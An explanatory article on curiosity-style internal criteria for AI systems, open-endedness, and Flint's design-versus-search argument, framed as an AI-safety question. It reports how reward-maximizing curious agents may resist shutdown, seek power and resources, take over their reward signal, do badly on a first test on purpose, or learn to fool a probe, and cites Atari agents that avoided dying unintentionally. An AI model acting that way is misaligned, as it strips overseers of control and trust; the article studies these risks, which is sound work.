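# Internal criteria such as curiosity and empowerment as guides for safer open-ended problem solving

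## Open-ended problems and criteria a system applies to itself

A self-directed criterion is a score that an artificial system computes from its own knowledge, abilities or judgement and uses to rank what to work on, without reference to a final goal. Curiosity is the nearest human counterpart. Engineers have built such scores since the early 1990s, at first to make robots and simulated agents explore without being told what to look for. The main kinds are learning progress, information gain, compression progress, interestingness and empowerment. The scores also have a possible use in AI safety, which is still largely hypothetical. Some writers hope that a system guided by curiosity would be less dangerous than one with a fixed target, while others expect it to be at least as dangerous.

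### Designing without final goals

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969, enlarged in later editions), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, asked how design can proceed without final goals. He was thinking of social planning, in which cities and institutions take decades to build and planners cannot foresee what their successors will want. Simon concluded that what planners call final goals are really criteria for choosing the starting conditions that the next generation will inherit.

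Simon argued that very general heuristics (rules of thumb) for what is interesting or novel can guide a search that has no fixed goal. Science already works this way, since researchers make discoveries without knowing beforehand what there is to discover. He thought the same process might suit social design.

Simon's example was Pittsburgh, whose renewal began with a plan to rebuild its centre, the Golden Triangle. Architects disagreed about how the result looked, but Simon considered that dispute largely irrelevant. He thought the first buildings mattered mainly because they showed that an attractive and workable centre was possible on that site. The construction that followed changed the city's appearance and its residents' attitudes. He compared such long projects to painting in oils, where each patch of pigment makes a pattern on the canvas that gives the painter new ideas, and those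 ideas lead to the next goal.

Simon advised planners to leave their successors as many alternatives as possible and to avoid commitments that nobody can undo. He also advised leaving them more knowledge and a greater capacity for experience. He gave no formulas, but some modern criteria resemble both parts of his advice. Empowerment measures options, while learning progress and information gain measure gains in knowledge. But empowerment in its standard form differs greatly from Simon's advice because it measures the options of the agent that computes it, not those of other people.

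### Agents, rewards and world models

Applying Simon's question to a machine requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the agent as the learner that makes the decisions, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a single number, the reward. In the textbook account of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward indicates how well the agent is performing. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to either one action or a set of probabilities over actions.

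Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets it out, is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is near 0, the agent considers little beyond the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it weighs distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. This matters for safety because an agent benefits from securing resources for much later use only if its score gives significant weight to rewards that far ahead.

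A world model is an agent's internal account of how its environment behaves, including what will follow from a given action in a given state. Agents can learn without one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how agents learn with one, using feedback from the environment to improve both the policy and the world model, and planning by trying out actions on the model. The paper reports that language-model agents now use world models successfully too. Most self-directed criteria depend on some kind of model, since a system cannot measure what it has learned without a record of what it expected.

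Rewards can be extrinsic or intrinsic, but writers sometimes define these terms differently. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation* treats a reward as extrinsic when it comes from the environment or from objects outside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, argue that it is a confusion to use "intrinsic" to mean "internal". A child who does mathematics homework to escape punishment has an extrinsic motive. So does a child who does it in the hope of getting a dream job years later, although that motive comes entirely from within. A child who does it because they enjoy mathematics has an intrinsic motive.

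Building on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, Oudeyer and Kaplan call a machine's measure intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what a robot expected and what its sensors then registered, regardless of what the information is about. A drive towards surprising situations is intrinsic by this definition. A drive to find food or water is not, and by the same reasoning neither is a drive to keep a battery charged, even though the battery is inside the robot. An intrinsic reward is not defined in terms of survival, fuel or money, but it may still give a system an instrumental incentive to secure them, meaning a reason to seek them because they help raise the reward.

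A self-directed criterion becomes an intrinsic reward when a learning system trains or plans to maximize it. Engineers can also use the criterion just to pick the next item from a list. Language-model agents typically start without a criterion in either role. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe these agents as working only on external inputs, without intrinsic motivation. They also regard intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning as an approximation of the human kind. The agent receives a bonus for solutions with desirable features, whereas a person may care about the task itself or reframe it to make it enjoyable.

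### What makes a system open-ended

"Open-ended" long had only loose definitions, such as a process that endlessly produces new and interesting things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a system as open-ended for a given observer when its successive artifacts are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a program, a proof or a plan.

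The observer watches the artifacts arrive and keeps a statistical model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, the size of its error, when it has seen the first t artifacts and predicts artifact number T, and write E for the average over chance. The conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

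If the observer stops learning at any moment, there will always be a later artifact that is even harder to predict. The observer can also always predict a given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it.

A television that shows random static meets only the learnability condition, because the observer gradually learns the distribution of the static and then finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels meets only the novelty condition, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues use a research laboratory as an example that meets both conditions, with a student elsewhere as the observer. A student who knows Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising. The student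 also ignores the papers' fonts. The formal definition represents this selectiveness through the choice of loss function, so "interesting" means whatever the observer has chosen to learn to predict.

Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them. It also depends on the timescale. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a huge space of simulated tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that horizon. They add that a superhuman system with a larger memory might still judge itself open-ended after people could no longer follow it. They argue that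 safety requires giving priority to human observers.

The definition also allows for a system that observes itself. When a system uses its own observations to improve, Hughes and colleagues say that an internal "proxy observer" steers it towards what an outside observer would find novel and learnable. A self-directed criterion is, in effect, the score this proxy observer assigns. In 2024 they classed foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as not open-ended, because those models learned from fixed datasets. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, including language models with memory and agents that modify themselves, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones.

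Novelty and learnability may not be enough. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward of initially unknown size. Suppose there are N actions, each with a fixed payoff between 0 and 1. Trying an action once reveals its payoff to infinitely many decimal places, which is formally an infinite amount of information, but identifying the best action takes at most log N. Zhu and Van Roy therefore count only the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time.

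They prove that most standard bandits fail this test, and they construct one that passes. In that bandit, the agent can switch on any finite set of components from an infinite supply. Each component is worth −1 on average, and the agent gains only by finding out which ones have positive value. There is always another component to investigate, and the knowledge is always useful. Their measure presupposes a reward, so it cannot guide a system that has no goal, but the objection applies to any criterion that measures the amount of information regardless of its use.

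*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, found a similar gap in practice. Its Abundance and Artifact Cost conditions had higher rates of novelty than its Creative condition, but their artifacts scored lower on a combined measure of textual complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.73 for Creative). When later artifacts did not build on earlier ones, novelty was mostly noise and nothing accumulated.

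### The criteria and what they measure

Learning progress is how fast a system's errors on an activity are falling. Information gain is how much an observation changes the system's beliefs, measured in bits. Compression progress is how many bits shorter the system's description of the same data becomes after learning. A system computes all three by comparing its own knowledge before and after learning.

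Empowerment measures an agent's ability to influence its future states through its actions, again in bits. Interestingness is a judgement that something is both new and worth pursuing, and the judge may be a rule, a person or a model. Hughes and colleagues favour language models, arguing that they have learned human notions of what is interesting from training on human writing.

The line between knowledge and competence is not always clear. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a form of learning progress based on abilities, in which a robot sets its own goals and is rewarded for getting better at reaching them. They also classify empowerment as knowledge-based, because it is calculated from estimated probabilities of what the sensors will register. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, classify it as a drive for competence. Their grouping is more useful for safety, because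 an agent with a higher empowerment score has more influence over what happens next.

Agents guided by different internal criteria can behave very differently, as Mantiuk and colleagues showed in a small grid world with ordinary floor, lava that kills the agent, and ice on which it slips at random. They ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly, but it kept returning to the ice to predict slips that remain unpredictable even with experience, and it often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that used the sum of the two scores explored most of the map and found more new states per death.

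### The safety hope and the argument against it

The case for self-directed criteria as a safety measure is scattered over several authors. Put together, it runs:

1. A fixed target invites exploitation of its flaws. A target that people can write down only approximates what they want, and a capable optimizer will find the places where the two differ.
2. A local criterion, such as learning progress, rewards understanding. It pays for improvement on whatever the system is working on, and stops paying when there is nothing left to learn there.
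3. Understanding yields artifacts that people can check, because a system that grasps how its own product works can build it from parts with simple and accurate explanations.
4. Such a system needs no far-reaching final goal. It only has to judge what is worth doing next, so it has no standing reason to gather power for the sake of some distant outcome.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) traces the familiar worry about fixed targets to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Here the regularity is the link between earning reward and doing the task. A LessWrong post, *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment*, argues that systems built around specific objectives may fail to anticipate every situation, whereas curious ones can adapt to new circumstances. The link between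 understanding and checking draws on Alex Flint's *Search versus design*, which ties trust in an artifact to knowing how it works. Rohin Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), questions the common assumption that any superintelligent agent must maximize some utility function over the long-term future.

However, a criterion that a system maximizes is itself a goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan, for example, propose to feed their measures to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which selects the actions that maximize the expected sum of future rewards. Claims about reward maximizers in general should therefore apply to curious ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes taking over the reward signal as the correct behaviour for such a system, and summarizes Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, because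 power makes almost any goal easier to reach. An agent rewarded for learning would thus have reasons to stay switched on, to acquire computers and instruments, and to resist being sent back to dull work. Its reward would not reflect what people lost as a result. Franceschelli and Musolesi also warn that, with more authentic forms of intrinsic motivation, an agent may enjoy tasks that are useless or too far from what anyone asked for, and that agents pursuing such tasks could escape human control.

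The opposing argument is strongest when a system accumulates the score over a long horizon, because the system then has future reward to protect. An example is an agent trained with a discount factor γ close to 1 to gather as much information as it can over several years. The argument is weaker for a program that ranks ten candidate experiments by expected information gain, prints the list and halts, because that program applies a criterion without having any future reward to protect.

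## What distinguishes design from search

The safety case for self-directed criteria depends on the assumption that a system which understands what it builds will produce things people can check. *Search versus design*, a 2020 post by Alex Flint on the online forum LessWrong, examines that assumption and compares two ways of engineering. In design, people learn how their materials behave and build an artifact step by step, as they do with bridges and web applications. In search, they write an objective function that scores candidates, then set up a process that tries many of them and keeps the one that scores best. Flint counts both machine learning and evolution as search.

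### Construction, factorization and stories

In Flint's account, design alternates between construction, which means putting existing materials together until something works, and factorization, which means rearranging the result into parts that a person can understand and reuse separately. A programmer might begin by writing everything in one long function and running it to see what happens. The programmer then moves a complicated piece, such as a routine that finds the minimum of a curve, into its own function with a short description: given a curve and a starting point, it returns the minimum. The programmer can now forget the routine's details, remember only the description, and resume construction with the new function as one of the materials.

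Flint calls such a description a story. A story is helpful if it is simple and accurate, and an artifact and a helpful story about it together form an abstraction layer. People building a shed rely on one when they think of timber as a strong material that they can cut but not bend, without knowing how the sawmill produced it. Database users rely on another when they think in rows and tables, which leaves out how the bits are arranged in memory.

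"Simple" here means easy for a human, which depends on what the human already knows. A ring in abstract algebra has a short definition but takes training to grasp, while people handle complicated social situations by intuition. Flint therefore prefers to measure a description's length in concepts its reader already has. "Accurate" means that someone can treat the artifact as if it were as simple as the story suggests without being harmed or surprised. A good story also shows where it is imprecise. Predicting the artifact's behaviour may not be enough, because an engineer also needs to know how to build with it.

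An abstraction layer can still be opaque inside. To use a neural network that tells dogs from cats, a person only needs to know that it takes a picture and returns a label with a probability. Flint reserves the term "comprehensible artifact" for an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of "glue" joining them at each level. A car qualifies because its owner can understand the engine separately from the transmission, and a mechanic can take the engine apart further, whereas nobody knew how to divide the network into crisp subsystems. Because the glue is limited, an inspector can check a very large artifact one level at a time and never has to understand more than a fixed amount at once.

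Either activity can go too far. With too much construction, an artifact becomes like a house where electricians keep adding cables and never remove the old ones. Some software companies make the opposite mistake and plan elaborate layers before building anything. Their stories then rest on guesses, because evidence about the materials comes from construction.

Flint also logged his own programming every ten minutes during about five hours of work on a small script. The work mostly felt like following recipes he already knew, and very little of it felt like searching. His goal became clearer as he worked. For example, he settled the layout of a configuration file while writing the code to read it. Simon described planners and painters who find their goals in much the same way, whereas search as Flint defines it needs an objective at the start. One person's introspection about one easy script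 is weak evidence, though, and Flint allowed that algorithmic puzzles might have felt different.

On this account, search is construction without factorization. A machine-learning system computes its score and the gradient, the direction of change that improves the score fastest, then adjusts the network slightly in that direction. No step reorganizes the network into intelligible parts. Flint expects the results to be unwieldy because most possible artifacts are unwieldy. Most valid Python programs are tangled, and well-organized networks occupy a tiny region of the space of all networks. Even if training started in that region, each step would probably lead out of it unless something kept the network there.

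### Sorting a list of integers

Flint's main example is a person who needs a program that sorts integers from smallest to largest, knows no sorting algorithms, and cannot tolerate a single error. The person could train a neural network or write a program in Python.

Sorting suits machine learning unusually well. The person training the network knows exactly what a correct answer looks like, can generate unlimited training examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. But even if the network passes every test, the tests contain a longest list and a largest number, and they guarantee nothing beyond those. Flint would not stake lives on such a network. Before trusting it, he would try to recover the story from the finished artifact by watching numbers pass through its layers, writing down in rough code what each piece seemed to do, and working out whether the pieces added up to a correct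 algorithm.

Flint does not spell out the written program, but a simple one would have two parts. The first inserts a new number into a list that is already in order, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none, so the list stays in order. The second starts with an empty list and uses the first part to insert the numbers one at a time, so the list is in order at every stage. This argument covers lists of any length, including lengths nobody has tried. Testing is still worthwhile, since the programmer may have mistyped something, but the tests are no longer the only evidence that the program works.

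Other engineers already work this way. The US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft based partly on tests and partly on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. Flint accepts testing alone for simple artifacts, but not for aircraft, autonomous cars or advanced AI.

One commenter on the post thought that the example was persuasive because of an unrealistic requirement. The commenter would choose the network over a human sorter if the inputs in use resembled those in the tests, but thought it better still to avoid building anything in which one wrong output is a catastrophe. Flint conceded that he had picked a poor toy problem, but maintained that some properties of an advanced AI system must hold at every step, and that people can establish them only by looking inside the system. The commenter agreed that such properties exist but doubted that they are as brittle as sorting,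 because an agent does not rethink all its motives before each action.

Another commenter pointed out that a formal proof can replace a story. People don't need to understand a sorting program to rely on it if it comes with a proof that it sorts correctly. This narrows Flint's claim considerably, since trust then depends on a story mainly where nobody can state exactly what counts as success. That is true of much open-ended work, but not of a good deal of mathematics.

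### Does the artifact work because of its story?

In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested distinguishing design from search by whether an artifact works because of the story or because of the evaluation. The written sorting program works because its author reasoned correctly about inserting numbers, and the network works because training corrected whatever sorted badly. Christiano acknowledged that the line is blurry. Engineers test and revise their designs, so most practical artifacts work for both reasons, and many work because they resemble earlier things that worked. Stories also come partly from search. People may search through mental models without noticing, which would explain why Flint's log recorded so little search.

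Flint replied that he had not thought of the story as causing anything. An air conditioner does not run because of its manual, and the manufacturer may well have written the manual afterwards. He cared only that the manual accurately describes how the machine works. He also thought that testing has a different role in design than evaluation has in search. When his code fails, he usually discovers a general kind of failure he had not foreseen, such as a service that sometimes returns an empty value where he expected text. He then corrects both the code and his story about the service.

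The air conditioner example does not quite settle Christiano's question. The manual can be written after the machine is built because the engineers understood the machine while they were building it, and the manual's author could ask them about it. When a search has produced the artifact, the author has nobody with that understanding to ask.

Christiano doubted that it would help to search for an artifact and a story about it together, scoring them as a pair. The story would still not be the reason the artifact works, and the result might be about as dangerous as an artifact found without a story. Flint agreed, because a search algorithm does not understand what it is constructing and so has no basis for judging whether a story is faithful. It is hard to choose what to score. If people rate the stories, the search will favour those they find convincing. If the score measures how well a story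 predicts the artifact's outputs, a false account of the mechanism can still score well.

*Search versus design* includes a real case of the second problem. Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks on medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, closely approximated each network's outputs. Flint had hoped to find networks whose inner workings could be explained simply, but the tree matched only the outputs and revealed nothing about the inside. On one task the tree and the network agreed on about 85 to 90% of test cases, so the tree couldn't explain the remaining cases, where an explanation would have mattered most.

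Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued in the comments that a tool for inspecting finished models can become part of the training objective, so that training favours models that pass inspection. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, is now attempting something similar. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guess-and-check and proposes looking at what a model would learn from each example, then selecting what to keep. For instance, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to keep the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate slang.

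Training a model against a probe, a small detector that reads its internal activity, carries a known risk: the model may learn to fool the probe and keep the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire reports a partial solution from its work on reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the readings as rewards. The method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model. This is encouraging for one behaviour, but detecting hallucinations is far from explaining how a model works.

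Researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, want to record structure in a network as training adds it. One of them explains why with an idea from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing from the finished code except how it responds to inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the training might still know what was in them. Ordinary training may never produce this worst case, but the possibility is a good reason to record the structure during training. ARC would also like to detect when a model's outputs look good for the wrong reasons, which is close to Christiano's original question. The same researcher acknowledges that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical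 conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold.

### Modular results and opaque designs

One commenter disputed Flint's claim that search has no need for factorization, citing another LessWrong post, *Evolution of Modularity*, on how biological systems are highly modular at several scales. The commenter expected deep learning to produce fairly modular minds too. Modules help a search process because it can change one without disrupting the others. Another reader was struck by how much sense an animal's anatomy makes, with a tube for food, bones for support and muscles to pull on them, even though evolution put it together by trial and error.

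Flint accepted the point about modules but replied that to understand a system, people also need stories about what its modules do. He added that biologists still do not fully understand trees after centuries of work. Someone else in the discussion said that medicine, which has to act on the details, often amounts to trying things and keeping what seems to help. The point about modules still weakens Flint's argument from counting, because if search favours modular results, it matters less that well-organized networks are rare among all possible networks. Experiments that compare evolved with trained networks can show how strongly search favours modularity.

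Human engineering also involves a lot of search. Farmers have bred plants and animals by selection for about 10,000 years, mostly without thinking of it as engineering. The smallpox vaccine came before anyone had a clear concept of a virus. According to the commenter who gave these examples, drug developers still rely more on search than on design, so doctors often have to try several drugs on a patient. Even a trained network has parts that people chose for a reason, so design and search are better seen as two ends of a scale.

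Design does not guarantee clarity either. Another commenter argued that Isaac Newton would work out very little from a pile of smartphones, because modern engineers depend on specifications and on experience with earlier phones. Flint agreed that people can design things that are hard to understand, such as badly documented software. He thought comprehensibility should be judged for an artifact and its documentation together. With the necessary background reading, he argued, Newton could learn how a phone works in under thirty years, since some people alive today have learned this from scratch by the age of thirty.

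Some tasks may have no compact story. The same commenter gave the example of software that turns a picture of a horse into a similar picture of a zebra, which may require more information about both animals than anyone can hold in mind. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University whose work Flint reviews, is more optimistic about prediction tasks. A finite dataset cannot determine one best model, so many models perform almost equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple enough to understand. Flint would also accept more complex models, as long as they came with an accurate manual, as a 3D printer does.

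### Four tests

Flint hoped that researchers would automate design, so that it could benefit from growing computing power as search does. In 2020 he wrote that nobody knew how. Christiano told him in another exchange that he was hopeful about design mainly because future designers might themselves be AI systems. Language models now write programs complete with documentation, so a builder may be a person or a machine, and it takes some care to tell whether it is designing. Four questions help:

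1. Account: does the builder develop an account of how the artifact works while building it?
2. Reuse: does the builder use the parts again elsewhere, relying on a description of what each part does?
3. Failure: when something goes wrong, does the builder correct a belief about the materials, or does a score merely go down?
4. Prediction: would the builder have predicted, from the account and before any testing, that the artifact would work?

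These tests were developed for this reference from Flint's post and the discussion around it; neither he nor his commenters proposed them as a set. The prediction test is a practical version of Christiano's question. Each test allows for degrees, since nearly every artifact results from both design and search.

Part of a script Flint wrote to set up projects on Google's cloud service can serve as a test case. The script has to wait while the service creates a project, so Flint wrote a loop that repeatedly checks the status, returns either success or an error message, and gives up after a time limit. For comparison, imagine a program that generates ten thousand candidate functions, runs each one against 200 recorded exchanges with the service, and keeps the one that handles the most exchanges correctly.

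Flint moved his loop into a separate function because the code had become complicated and a short description could cover it, so he worked out the description along with the code. He could reuse the function wherever a script has to wait for a slow operation, because he can tell from the description what the function needs. The search produces a winning candidate with a score, perhaps 198 out of 200, but no such description. The candidate might work elsewhere too, but the only way to find out would be to record more exchanges and run it again.

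The failure test separates the two methods most clearly. Flint's script received error code 403, which normally means the server is refusing access, so he spent some time changing how the script proved its identity. Then he tried the names of projects that did and did not exist, and found that the service also returns 403 for a project that does not exist yet. This applies to every later request about a project. In the imagined search, a candidate that misread the code would lose a few points, and a rival could win those points just by recognizing the project names in the recordings.

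Flint could have predicted before running his loop that it would stop even if the service never finished creating the project, because the time limit guarantees it. The winning candidate's score alone would not justify the same prediction unless the recordings included an operation that never finished.

A builder can only learn from failures that occur. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* points out that testing and revising does not generally draw attention to a problem that never shows up in testing. Its example is a medieval lord who watches an enemy prepare gunpowder, thinks it looks like alchemy, and has no idea that it is dangerous. Flint's mistaken belief about code 403 came to light only because his script queried a project that did not exist yet.

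Some cases pass one test and fail another. A programmer could divide the winning candidate into parts and document them. The parts would then be reusable, but the account would still have come after the artifact. A language model might write Flint's loop and its description together, which appears to pass the account test, but the description might only sound right. To check, someone can ask the model to predict, from the description alone, what the function will do with an untried input, and then run the function on that input.

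## Learning progress

The simplest curiosity methods reward an agent for surprises like the one Flint had with error code 403. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. Errors tend to be largest where the agent has spent little time, so an agent that seeks them will explore. It may also get stuck, and researchers proposed learning progress as a remedy.

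### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the simple reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Write xₜ for the screen at step t and aₜ for the agent's action. One network, φ, condenses each screen into a shorter list of numbers, and another, f, predicts the list for the next screen. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

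rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Although the agents never saw a game's score during training, one version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers lead players towards new sights as they succeed, so following curiosity often raises the score too. In games without this link, a curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one.

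But prediction errors can also stay high because there is nothing to learn. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static. Even a perfect model of static cannot predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest one. Agents that received both a curiosity reward and a point for reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal after much longer training. The television was especially distracting because the agent could change the channel at any time and so produce new prediction errors.

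Prediction errors can persist even when their source is not truly random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. A robot that seeks prediction errors might therefore keep hitting the wall, learning nothing and perhaps damaging itself.

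### Rewarding the fall in error

A learning-progress criterion rewards a decrease in prediction error instead of the error itself. In a version Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the system predicts an outcome, learns from what happens, and predicts the same outcome again. The reward is the first error minus the second. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that chance can easily distort a comparison based on a single experience, and that the method does not work for learners that memorize examples. Such a learner could store one frame of static, predict it perfectly the second time, and receive the full reward for memorizing noise.

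Comparing average errors over time causes a different problem. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that tries to predict how a leaf will move in the wind, then turns to a white wall and predicts that it will stay white. Its error drops sharply, but only because it has switched to something easier to predict.

Oudeyer and colleagues designed an algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, that compares like with like:

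1. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and the readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many examples (about 250 in the paper's cost estimates), the algorithm divides it in two at some value of one sensor or motor variable. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
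3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's examples, and its own list of past errors.
4. After each action, the robot adds the new error to the list for that region. It then subtracts the region's current average error from the average 15 predictions earlier. Each average covers about 25 errors, which smooths out chance variation.
5. To choose its next action, the robot considers several candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one with the highest expected progress.

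Suppose a robot can choose among four activities, and its average errors before and after ten trials are as follows:

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting static | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A task that is too hard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A learnable task | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A mastered task | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction errors keeps choosing static, which it can never learn to predict, while one rewarded for reducing its errors chooses a learnable task and leaves it when the errors stop falling. Oudeyer and colleagues tested a physical robot on a baby's play mat with objects to handle. It began with easy situations, gradually moved to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

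The table also shows a weakness, since the hard task scores the same as the static even though the robot might be able to learn it after mastering something else. The robot will only find out if it sometimes tries activities that look hopeless. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) raises the more general problem that a system has to choose what to study before it can measure the resulting progress. It can try to learn to predict which activities will bring progress, but this is difficult because the answer changes as the system learns, each measurement may require a whole round of training, and it is hard to tell which examples caused an improvement.

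### Forgetting and relearning

If falling errors earn a reward, a system might seem to have a reason to forget what it knows and learn it again. None of the experiments described here tested for this, but the arithmetic shows when it would pay. Let e₀, e₁, …, e_T be the system's errors on a fixed test, measured at successive times. If the reward is negative whenever the error rises, the total without discounting is

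(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e_T₋₁ − e_T) = e₀ − e_T

Everything cancels except the first and last errors. In the example, forgetting the learnable task costs 0.15 as the error rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and relearning it earns 0.15, so a full cycle earns nothing. Discounting makes deliberate forgetting worse than useless. Over an unlimited future, the total becomes

e₀ − (1 − γ)(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …)

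Every later error now reduces the total, so the best policy is to learn quickly and not forget.

The result changes if the system counts only improvements. Each cycle then earns 0.15, and a hundred cycles earn 15, while learning the task permanently could earn at most 0.40. If the system counts the size of every change in either direction, each cycle earns 0.30.

Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm is fairly safe from this problem. Its reward is negative when errors rise, and its separate predictors prevent practice in one region from erasing what the robot learned in another. The version they tested also planned only one step ahead, so the robot could not accept a loss of reward now to regain it later.

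But even with negative rewards for forgetting, the total depends on e₀, so a system that can influence its first test has a reason to do badly on it. The cancellation also applies only to a fixed test, and each new activity brings a new starting error. A system that invents its own tests could memorize one list of random digits after another. Its error on each list would fall from high to nearly zero, and it would earn as much reward as it would for learning something useful. This need for new material gives a system that plans far ahead a reason to acquire resources.

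### Game agents that avoided dying

Burda and colleagues found something close to an instrumental incentive for survival in their Atari experiments. They had removed the signal that tells an agent when a game has ended, so death was treated like any other change in the game. They removed it because it can reveal what the designers want. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well just by collecting one point for every moment it stays alive.

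The agents avoided dying even though they were not explicitly rewarded for surviving. Death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it offered little reward. In *Breakout*, every brick the ball removes makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Burda and colleagues propose that the agent keeps playing to avoid this reset.

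These agents sought prediction error, not learning progress, but an agent rewarded for progress should have a similar reason to stay alive, because dying returns it to a familiar opening screen where it has little left to learn. The same reward would favour dying if losing a life took the player to an unfamiliar level. An agent with a reason to survive can also fail to survive, as the agent that sought information gain in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world often did when it slid into the lava. Still, the Atari result is good evidence that a curiosity reward can make an agent preserve itself without anyone intending it, at least in a game.

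### Language models that choose their own tasks

An agent with thousands of possible goals cannot practise each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small language model to estimate its own chance of reaching any goal described in text. The system estimates progress by comparing the model's current estimate with one from an earlier saved version. Because the model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related goals. The system usually picks goals in proportion to estimated progress, but makes at least 20% of its choices at random.

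Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent combines objects to grow plants, then plant-eating animals, then carnivores. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects available, and only about 25 involved carnivores. Over 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached 90% success in every category without groups of goals drawn up by people. A method with such groups learned faster, partly because one group contained all the impossible goals. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.01 on average for picking up objects, but by 0.30 for carnivores.

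MAGELLAN ignores the direction of change, so a goal scores highly whether the agent is getting better or worse at it. This makes sense for choosing what to practise, since an agent that is losing a skill should return to it. If the same measure were the reward to maximize, the agent would receive 0.30 per cycle in the example above. MAGELLAN avoids this because it uses the score only to select goals and rewards the agent for reaching them.

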